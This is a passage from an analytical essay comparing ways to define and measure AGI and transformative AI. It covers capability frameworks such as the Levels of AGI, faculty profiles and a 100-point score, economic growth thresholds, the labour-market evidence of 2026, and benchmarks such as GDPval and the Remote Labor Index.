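The grades measure quality of performance less precisely, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use phrases such as "operate successfully" instead of percentiles. They give ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same grade, although they rate Claude higher on autonomy and on the complexity of the goals it can pursue. G.4 also again raises the problem of counting domains, since whether a system covers a majority of human cognitive domains depends on whether law, for example, counts as one domain or a dozen.

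Krakauer points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in 19 language models with results on five common benchmarks, and found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation.

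The choice of tasks for an AGI test matters even if abilities rise and fall together so closely that almost any selection would rank the models in the same order. The correlation is partly a result of timing, as later models are better at nearly everything, and it appears to be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92 per cent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in reasoning, although the later group contained only four models. A correlation between models also does not measure how each ability compares with people's. Every new model could improve at coding and at asking for help together, and still be at the 99th percentile in one and the 45th in the other.

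### Testing faculties instead of tasks

Google DeepMind returned to the measurement problem in March 2026, when Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, proposed testing the mental faculties behind tasks instead of the tasks themselves. Of the ten faculties they list, eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting a wrong impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

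This replaces an open-ended list of tasks with a short list of faculties. The list includes attention and memory rather than bookkeeping, since a bookkeeper needs attention to notice a duplicate invoice and memory to recall how the firm handled the last one.

Testing would have three stages. First, the system takes a varied set of tests for each faculty, some of which should be easy for people and hard for AI. Developers must not have seen the items beforehand, and an independent party audits both the tests and the results. Second, a large sample of people takes the same tests with the same instructions and tools. Tools matter because a history quiz taken with web search tests the ability to search rather than memory. Finally, the researchers calculate what percentage of the human sample the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles rather than one overall grade.

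The new framework compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. This makes sense for a faculty like attention, because every adult has some and there is no separate group of "skilled" people. For specialised knowledge, it makes the standard much lower. Suppose one adult in 20 can program. A system that is worse than every programmer but better than everyone else would be at the 95th percentile of the sample, but at the bottom of the skilled group. Even at the 99th percentile of the sample, it would beat only four out of five programmers, which is Competent rather than Expert on the 2023 grid. Burnell and colleagues include legal, medical and coding knowledge under memory, so the difference affects their tests.

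The new framework is stricter in another respect. The 2023 grid requires a given level on most tasks, but under the new one, a clear weakness in any of the ten faculties shows that a system lacks human generality, even if it is strong in the other nine.

Few people are above the median in all ten faculties, so a system that manages it is also less ordinary than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching at least half of the human sample, which is true for each faculty taken separately. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the true proportion must be higher, but it would still be well under half.

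The framework is not yet a working test. DeepMind's researchers found large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, and DeepMind was working with academics on private replacements. The framework sets no score at which a system becomes an AGI. Even if a system scored at the 99th percentile in every faculty, the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample of people contains the full range of human ability. They also concede that research has yet to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work, so they want companies to test a system on the actual job before relying on it.

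### A score out of 100

A group from outside DeepMind had already gone further and given named models numerical scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". The group took its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities beneath it and many narrow ones at the base. Hendrycks and colleagues score systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 is an AGI.

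| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 29 out of 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which are roughly what schools teach. It earned 28 out of 70 on the other seven abilities combined. Its mathematics score had risen to full marks, although Morris and colleagues had noted mathematics as a weak point in 2023. It still scored zero on storing new experiences for later.

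"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that the total depends heavily on the equal weights. Counting only the three school subjects would have given GPT-5 a score of 97 per cent. The paper also warns that a sum can hide a crippling weakness, since a system with 90 points and none for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. It therefore recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total, much as Burnell and colleagues later did with their profiles.

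One advantage over the Levels of AGI is that psychologists had settled the list of abilities before anyone applied it to AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly for breadth because a developer can't pass by choosing the abilities that suit its system. The paper also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues still made many choices of their own when they adapted the tests and set the weights, and it recommends making those choices public.

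The comparison with people is looser than the name "well-educated adult" implies. A full score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which many people with degrees have not. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and let anyone judge whether a system can do them, so two graders can reach different totals. They regard this open format as a strength because a fixed set of questions goes out of date and companies can train their models on it. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing tests, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Calculating a percentile requires testing people, which is slower and more expensive but gives "human-level" a much firmer meaning.

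Hendrycks and colleagues also differ from Morris and colleagues over workarounds. A model with poor long-term memory can reread a very long document each time, and one with unreliable recall can look facts up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. They argue that rereading is inefficient and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. But under the first of the 2023 principles, how a system gets the answer should not matter. If a program that searches its own notes keeps the books as well as a bookkeeper who remembers them, Morris and colleagues would have to give it the same rating for bookkeeping, and could mark it down only on tasks where the workaround failed.

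Both groups separate AGI from economic value more sharply than OpenAI did. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. That is a good argument against defining AGI by revenue, but it has less force against the charter, because no phone outperforms people at most work. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a proposal for refining such scores, gives the more relevant case of a system that could pass every test of general ability but would be too expensive or slow for anyone to employ.

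The scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues still gave the same two totals on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 figures. GPT-5 came out about a year before GPT-6 Astra, so its score of 57 per cent shows where models stood in 2025, not how far today's models are from AGI.

### Legg's minimal AGI

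Legg has since described a simpler scale of minimal AGI, full AGI and artificial superintelligence in *The arrival of AGI*, a December 2025 podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. A minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. A full AGI covers the whole of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

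Legg's proposed test has two stages. The system must first pass a comprehensive set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for a weak point, and if they find none, it qualifies. This partly solves the problem the 2023 paper left open, because it gives critics a fixed period to find a failure.

Minimal AGI is easier to reach than Competent AGI in one way and harder in another. Most people do not reconcile ledgers, so a minimal AGI could be bad at bookkeeping. A test for Competent AGI might well include bookkeeping and compare the system with people who do it. But a Competent AGI may fail some tasks, whereas a system would fail Legg's test if the search teams found a single task that people can typically do and it could not.

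It is also a lower standard than the one DeepMind now uses for AGI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), summarised a September 2026 *Financial Times* interview with Legg and gave DeepMind's definition as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. That is close to Legg's full AGI, so on his timetable a system could be a minimal AGI for several years before it met DeepMind's definition.

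In the same interview, Legg kept to his earlier estimate of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and said it was premature to announce that AGI had arrived. He granted that models such as Astra could do some impressive things, but did not think they met even OpenAI's own definition.

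## Transformative AI: judging a system by its effect on the economy

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it is general or resembles a human mind. The definition is based on a system's effects, whereas OpenAI's charter and DeepMind's Levels of AGI define AGI by comparing a system with people. Holden Karnofsky introduced it in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, that was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its main priorities.

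### Karnofsky's two definitions

Open Philanthropy chose causes partly by how many people they affected and how deeply. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this test by asking which developments in history had mattered most and whether AI could match them. He considered these to be the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he defined transformative AI as AI that leads to a transition at least comparable to one of them.

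That wording leaves a great deal to judgement, and Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It qualifies if it can do everything human scientists do, without human help, to develop a technology that people later credit with driving such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Finally, it qualifies if it drives the transition itself, as AI used for surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

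The part about jobs resembles OpenAI's charter, published two years later, but Karnofsky settled several points that OpenAI left open. He allowed "most" to be measured by either jobs or wages, required the machine to cost about as much as a person, and specified work as it was in 2016. Because the year is fixed, a service still counts for the same share of the total after automation has made it cheap, which the charter does not ensure.

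The part about jobs is also a test of ability, so a system that no firm had yet used could meet it. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, but he thought a system that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the simple one too.

Open Philanthropy later explained that most people took "transformative AI" to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change than he had in mind. To show the difference, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It was also much larger than the second and third industrial revolutions, so an invention as important as electric power could fall short of the standard.

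### The case for leaving out generality

A government facing mass unemployment or a leap in a rival's weapons has to respond whether or not the machines responsible have feelings or work as a single program. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave much the same reason for the definition in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). She said people would otherwise ask whether an AI could love, while Open Philanthropy cared about its effects on the world, which might be intensely good or intensely bad.

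Those effects might come from a system with large gaps in its abilities. Karnofsky's example is an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did and still be unable to do most other jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new experiences. A successor with the same defect could not be an AGI on their scale, even if it helped to cure many diseases, so someone who watched only for AGI could miss a transformative system.

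In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) similarly object to "human-level AI", "high-level machine intelligence" and AGI, because these terms imply that the main concern should be humanlike or sufficiently general systems. They also distinguish three levels of transformation. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one area of life, such as warfare. Broadly transformative AI changes most areas, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI matches the agricultural or industrial revolution, which was Karnofsky's standard. People who disagree about whether AI is "already transformative" may have different levels in mind.

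Cotra conceded to Filan that the definition isn't concrete. An automated laboratory, a surveillance state and an economy without office workers could all qualify, and a government would prepare for each differently. Ministers couldn't tell from a forecast of transformative AI within ten years whether to start with welfare payments, privacy law or the rules for testing medicines.

### Growth as a yardstick

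In a 2020 draft report, Cotra replaced the historical comparison with a number. The world economy grew by roughly 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and 1 per cent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. She therefore defined transformative AI as software that makes growth ten times faster again. She told Filan that output now doubles about every 25 years and would double every two and a half with transformative AI.

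An economy that grows at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3 per cent that is 0.693 ÷ 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30 per cent it is 0.693 ÷ 0.262, or a little over two and a half years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 1.1 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 |
| 7% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

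Nobody could mistake growth of 30 per cent a year for ordinary progress, because it would make the economy about fourteen times larger in ten years. A good decade might add a percentage point or two to the growth rate, which is small enough that economists can argue for years about whether a new technology caused it. The test needs to cover the whole world, because a small country can grow by 30 per cent in a year after it finds oil or ends a war.

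The argument for taking such a rate seriously is that growth is now limited by the supply of workers, and AI could remove that limit. Firms can build more machines but not more people, and each extra machine adds less when there is nobody to run it. If AI could do the workers' part as well, the economy could produce more of everything it needs to grow. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would sharply raise growth and reduce labour's share of income.

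The main argument against it is that even unlimited machine intelligence would face bottlenecks, because it would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and human users. The economist Ben Jones makes this argument in work that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. A drug trial that requires observing patients for two years will take two years, however clever its designer is. Jones concludes that AI able to do a broad range of tasks matters more for growth than AI that is brilliant at a few, which counts against Karnofsky's example of a system that transforms the world through science alone.

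Economists have since proposed a much lower threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine problems for economists, from income distribution to human well-being. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, so it rises when an economy gets more from the same workers and machines. The phrase "at least three to five times" leaves unclear whether growth at four times the average would be enough.

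Suppose an economy grows by 3 per cent a year and one point of that comes from total factor productivity. If labour and capital contributed as much as before, tripling that point would raise growth to 5 per cent, which doubles output in 14 years. Multiplying it by five would raise growth to 7 per cent, which doubles output in 10. Firms would probably invest more in such an economy and push growth higher, but it would still be far below Cotra's 30 per cent. An economist and a reader of Cotra who both predict transformative AI by 2035 may therefore expect very different rates of growth.

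| Version | What has to happen | Ability or use |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's simple definition, 2016 | A transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Use |
| Karnofsky's detailed definition, 2016 | AI can do most of the work of 2016 at human cost, or drives such a transition through science or as a technology itself | Ability for the work, mostly use for the rest |
| Cotra, 2020 | The world economy grows ten times as fast | Use, assumed wherever it is profitable |
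| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 | Total factor productivity grows at least three to five times as fast as its historical average | Use |

### Too late for a warning

Growth of 30 per cent a year would be unmistakable, but only in retrospect, because statistical offices publish figures after a period has ended and then revise them. A single year of such growth might be a recovery from a slump, so a careful economist would wait for two or three more. After three years at that rate, output would already have more than doubled.

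The decisive events may come even earlier. Open Philanthropy suggests that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been practically guaranteed by 1810, though most had yet to occur. Output figures from that time would have shown little sign of a jump. Open Philanthropy thinks that, within a few decades, developments in AI could practically guarantee a similar transformation, well before its full effects appear.

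Economic statistics might miss some of the change. Agrawal and colleagues cite the economists Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that gross domestic product (GDP) misses much of what AI provides, including free digital services and higher-quality personalised services. If a patient used to pay £100 for a consultation and now gets equally good advice from a free program, measured output falls by £100 although the patient is better off.

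Forecasters of transformative AI therefore need an earlier sign to watch for, and in practice they choose an ability. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a single model that would cause the transition if people used copies of it everywhere. Her reference point was a virtual worker that could do what a person can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought such a worker would be sufficient for a transformation, though not strictly necessary. At a conference in September 2025, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek similarly asked economists to assume the arrival of what Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". This means millions of systems at least as capable as the brightest people in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

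Cotra's growth threshold also assumes a level of use. It measures how fast the economy would grow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable to do so, which makes the economic effect partly hypothetical. A system could meet the threshold even if a worldwide ban kept actual growth at 3 per cent.

### Ability or effect

Morris and colleagues would avoid these difficulties with their fourth principle, under which a system can count as AGI because of what it is able to do, even if law, custom or caution delays its use. They distinguish a definition based on how much labour AI has replaced, which requires deployment, from one based on how much it could replace.

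Judging a system by its abilities rather than its economic effect gives the more sensible answer when a company is cautious. If OpenAI had kept the finished Astra in the laboratory for a year of safety tests, the model would have had the same abilities but no effect on economic output. It would be strange to say that it wasn't AGI because OpenAI was still testing it, and a government worried about theft or misuse would want to know that it existed.

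Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that a technology's economic impact depends on diffusion, the process by which firms and institutions adopt it and adapt to it, so no threshold of ability marks when that impact arrives. If they are right, an announcement of AGI would do little to help a finance ministry decide when to act.

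Both positions could be correct, since AGI might arrive on a definite date and change very little for years. The disagreement that matters for policy is about how long that delay would be, because a test of ability gives a much more useful warning if widespread use follows in two years than if it follows in thirty.

A calculation shows how much the delay affects a definition based on growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as many interdependent tasks, so cheap contract review is of limited use without people to do what the contracts require. If AI did half of all tasks, measured by spending, for free, the people released from them could double the output of the other half. Customers would also switch partly towards the free services, which would double the value of output again at the paper's assumed degree of substitution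 (an elasticity of 0.5). Output would rise fourfold and then stop rising.

If firms made that change in five years, output would double every two and a half years, which is Cotra's threshold. If they took thirty years, growth would be less than 5 per cent a year. The machines and the final level of output are the same in both cases. In this example, the abilities of AI determine how far output can rise, but a growth threshold largely measures how quickly firms deploy it.

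There is good reason to expect some delay in AI's economic effects. In a model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, firms have long organised their work so that it rarely requires solving unusual problems. A sudden supply of AI that can solve such problems is of little use to these firms until managers redesign the work.

Morris and colleagues treat the obstacles to use as separate from the technology, but the two are harder to separate when a system is unreliable in ways its users can't see. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares such a system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans sag dangerously. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If they consider an average above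 6 metres unsafe, they should refuse to cross, even though the engineer's average looks acceptable.

The long spans represent tasks on which the AI tends to be wrong. A law firm that can't tell which contracts the AI will misread may sensibly avoid using it for any of them, even if its average score is excellent. If the AI could indicate where it was reliable, the firm could use it for those contracts and keep lawyers on the rest. Gans offers a theory and doesn't measure how often this happens. If it happens often, some apparent resistance to AI is a reasonable response to a weakness in the technology. A test for the Levels of AGI should detect that weakness, since knowing when to ask for help is one of the metacognitive tasks.

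Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the decision. They recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, and adjusting workforce policy in response to observed effects such as job losses and changes in productivity. I find this more useful than choosing one test for every purpose. A system that can attack power stations is dangerous if stolen, even if it has no customers yet. A retraining programme for bookkeepers can reasonably wait for signs that firms need fewer bookkeepers.

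### Altman on inertia

Sam Altman gave the case for diffusion some support in a podcast released on 23 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he admitted he had been wrong to expect rapid disruption after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, because people keep doing the same things and buying from the same companies. He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He also disagreed with Shopify head Tobi Lütke's prediction that every business would be up for grabs in 2026, though he thought many software businesses were.

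Altman welcomed the delay, which he expects to make the transition smoother. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) quotes him as saying that "built-in inertia" is probably a good feature of human society.

Altman gave several explanations for the delay, which affect the argument over ability differently. One was habit. He admitted that he still works through his email by hand, although he has OpenAI's agent, Codex, to do it. Another was design. He said the industry has all the technological pieces but has not yet made the product that changes how people use them, and he called this mostly a product failure. A third appears in a translation of the interview, Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), where he says he is limited most by how little relevant information the AI has about him. Habit fits Morris and colleagues' view that obstacles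 to use have little to do with the technology. The other two explanations concern what the whole system can do for its user, and both might lower its score on a fair test of ability.

Altman has an interest in attributing slow change to habit, because the alternative explanation is that OpenAI's models are less useful than the company expected. But his admission that change has been slow goes against his earlier forecast and what a company seeking investors would normally want to say. It is reasonable evidence that businesses have changed more slowly than OpenAI expected, but weak evidence about why.

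### What the evidence of 2026 measures

The number of people who use AI has grown quickly. About 49 per cent of American adults use AI chatbots, according to it-daily's *Growing resistance*, which does not name the survey behind the figure. The number of users is a poor measure of economic effect, because someone who asks for a recipe once a month counts the same as a programmer who uses AI all day.

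Employment has changed much less. Korinek and colleagues, in a paper for The Anthropic Institute in September 2026, describe the effects on the labour market so far as "relatively muted", even though measured use of AI has grown rapidly. They base this on economy-wide data, and note that studies of starting wages in the most exposed occupations have had mixed results. National figures can hide severe job losses in a single occupation. If junior bookkeepers were half a per cent of the workforce and a fifth of them lost their jobs, unemployment would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

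The evidence on productivity is mostly older and comes largely from trials of particular tasks. Gans cites a 2023 online experiment in which ChatGPT improved the speed and quality of professional writing, and a 2025 study in which an AI assistant raised the average output of customer-support staff, though much more for some workers and problems than for others. In a 2023 field experiment, management consultants did better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar. These studies compare people working with and without AI. They can't show whether a whole firm or country produces more, because someone who saves an hour on a report may spend it making the report longer.

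Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ widely. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* predicts large productivity gains, because generative AI spreads faster than earlier technologies of similar importance, but argues that massive and lasting unemployment is unlikely. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns that AI could change the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster. It is a call to prepare, and signing it did not require a forecast of rapid growth. Daron Acemoglu signed it, although his published estimate of AI's effect on output is among the lowest.

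Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios to show what these different expectations would mean, without assigning them probabilities. In the modest scenario, which is close to Acemoglu's estimate, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 per cent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one. They also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. Using the median answers, the model produced a result close to the substantial scenario, with 4 per cent fewer people in cognitive jobs by 2030. Because this result is based on public expectations, it is not evidence of any effect.

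Even the extreme scenario falls short of Cotra's threshold. In that scenario, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent. GDP grows by 15 per cent a year and doubles in five years, half as fast as Cotra requires. A government that waited for AI to meet her definition before helping the unemployed would act far too late.

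The model leaves out several things that could make the change larger, including advances in robotics and some ways AI research could speed up further automation. It does include faster discovery of new ideas, but this adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work. Korinek and colleagues think that figure is probably a lower bound. The small effect gives some support to Jones's argument about bottlenecks, but it comes from assumptions similar to his rather than from observation.

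Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so the quiet labour market of 2026 is to be expected under any of them. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it could mean either that the effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun.

The figures count against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy in Karnofsky's simple sense, or in the sense that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use. They count less clearly against Cotra's version, which assumes that firms use AI wherever it is profitable, because firms are not yet doing so if Altman is right about inertia. The figures provide almost no evidence about whether AI meets the charter's definition, the Levels of AGI or the part of Karnofsky's detailed definition about jobs, because all three test ability. Trials on real tasks are better evidence for those definitions.

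Over a longer period, employment figures would also become evidence of a system's ability. Suppose a company announced in 2026 that its system outperformed bookkeepers at a tenth of the cost, but firms still employed as many bookkeepers in 2040. Habit and regulation might explain a delay of a few years, but after fourteen years it would be more likely that the system couldn't do the job.

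## How to count most of the work

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Checking whether a system does this requires choosing a unit of work, a year and a standard. The unit could be jobs, tasks, hours or pay, and the standard could be quality, cost or both. Each choice can change whether the system outperforms humans at more than 50 per cent of the work.

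### A hundred workers

A hypothetical economy has 100 workers: 60 carers who earn $30,000 a year, 30 clerks who earn $60,000 and 10 specialists who earn $200,000. A company builds a system that does all of the clerks' and specialists' work better than they do, but none of the carers' work. Clerks and specialists make up 40 per cent of the workers and earn $3.8 million of the $5.6 million paid in wages, so the system covers 40 per cent of the work by headcount and 68 per cent by pay.

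Counting hours gives another answer. If carers work 25 hours a week, clerks 40 and specialists 50, the system covers 1,700 of the 3,200 hours worked each week, or 53 per cent.

Tasks are the most awkward unit, because somebody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose an official list gives each of the three occupations ten tasks, and the system does 20 of the 30. If it can also write up the carers' visit notes, plan their rota and order their supplies, it does 23 of the 30, or 77 per cent, even if those three tasks take a carer only twenty minutes a day.

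| Unit | Work the system can do | All work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Weekly hours | 1,700 | 3,200 | 53% |
| Listed tasks | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| Annual pay | $3.8 million | $5.6 million | 68% |

A system that could do only the carers' work would cover 60 per cent of workers and 32 per cent of pay. A government worried about unemployment has good reason to count workers, while a tax office that depends on income tax would care more about pay.

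The standard for counting work matters as much as the unit. Suppose the system does a specialist's work better than the specialist, but computing and checking bring its cost to $250,000 a year. If the standard is quality alone, the system still covers 68 per cent of pay. If it must also be cheaper than the worker, only the clerks' work counts, and the share falls to 32 per cent.

### When success makes the work cheap

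If competition drives the price of the system's work down to a tenth of what the clerks and specialists earned, customers who buy the same amount of everything pay $380,000 for that work and still pay $1.8 million for care. The system's share of total spending falls from 68 per cent to about 17 per cent, although the system itself has not changed. A definition that measured "most" by current spending would stop counting it as an AGI only because its work had become cheaper.

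Customers have also saved $3.42 million, and they will spend some of it on things the system can't do, since people need only so many tax returns, however cheap they become. As they ask for more care, employers compete for the same 60 carers and wages rise. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. A string quartet still needs four players, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. If customers spent their whole saving on care, the system's share would be only 7 per cent.

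But whether the share falls depends on how strongly customers switch to whatever has become cheaper, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of the system's work relative to the price of care falls to a tenth of what it was, spending on that work relative to spending on care is multiplied by 0.1^(1 − σ).

| σ | What customers do | System's share of spending |
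|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buy the same amounts as before | 17% |
| 0.5 | Buy somewhat more of the cheap work | 40% |
| 1 | Divide their spending as before | 68% |
| 2 | Switch heavily to the cheap work | 95% |

Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in their economic scenarios. At that value the system would drop below half of all spending.

The usual remedy is a task basket, a fixed list of tasks with weights from a past year, before AI had much effect on prices. Tom Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020 in his 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being able to do about a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. With fixed weights, the system in the example stays at 68 per cent however cheap its work becomes. Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI avoids the same problem because it is tied to the work of 2016.

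A fixed basket goes out of date, however. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and tractors and combine harvesters now do most of that work faster and more cheaply than people. If jobs were still weighted as they were in 1800, machines would have outperformed humans at most economically valuable work for decades, although nobody considers these machines AGI. The mix of work may now be changing faster. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, and that clients were asking for new combinations of skills.

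In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue that new jobs are less of a problem for a test of AI than for a test of older machines. Electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people moved into. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, without special training for the test, would probably have general enough skills to do new jobs too. The argument is much weaker for a system that does only 60 per cent of the basket, because people may move into the kinds of work it failed at.

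### GDPval: comparing finished work

OpenAI has built a test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), that comes close to the charter's wording. *GDPval* covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 per cent of American GDP. They are the occupations with the highest total pay in each sector, among those whose tasks are at least 60 per cent digital. Together they earn about $3 trillion a year. American wages total well over $10 trillion, so even a perfect score would leave the jobs that earn most of that money untested.

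Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a design. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled human and AI products against each other. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Some experts may have guessed which products were made by AI, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

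In the first results, from October 2025, the experts rated 47.6 per cent of the work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the human's. Developers have since replaced every model in the comparison. The 47.6 per cent includes ties, whereas the charter requires a system to outperform people. A system with 30 per cent wins, 25 per cent ties and 45 per cent losses would score 55 per cent, even though experts preferred the human's work more often than the system's.

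The score isn't a share of wages either. OpenAI chose the occupations by total wages but gave each of them five tasks in the public set, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations but doesn't weight them by GDP. Weighting by hours would be difficult too, because the published task times differ. Patwardhan and colleagues give a median of five hours for the public tasks, while *Joules-to-GDP* gives 2.34 hours for GDPval.

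GDPval also shows how far apart quality and cost can be. An average task cost $361 in a professional's time. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its version for less than a dollar, which makes it 474 times cheaper, but an expert then needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to check it. The work was good enough 39 per cent of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61 per cent from scratch, the average cost is

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307.

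The saving is 15 per cent. By the same formula, using AI saves money once its work is good enough about 24 per cent of the time. A firm could therefore profit from a system whose work is worse than a professional's on three tasks out of four.

That calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing products. The experts most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", but considered about 3 per cent catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or recommended fraud. If that sample was typical, about one in 55 of all GPT-5's products was catastrophic. A single catastrophic mistake could easily cost more than the $54 that a firm saves on each task.

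### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Remote Labor Index in the same month as GDPval. The index counts work in whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and assembled 240 projects that included architectural plans, product designs, animated videos and games. The projects had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours each.

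An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

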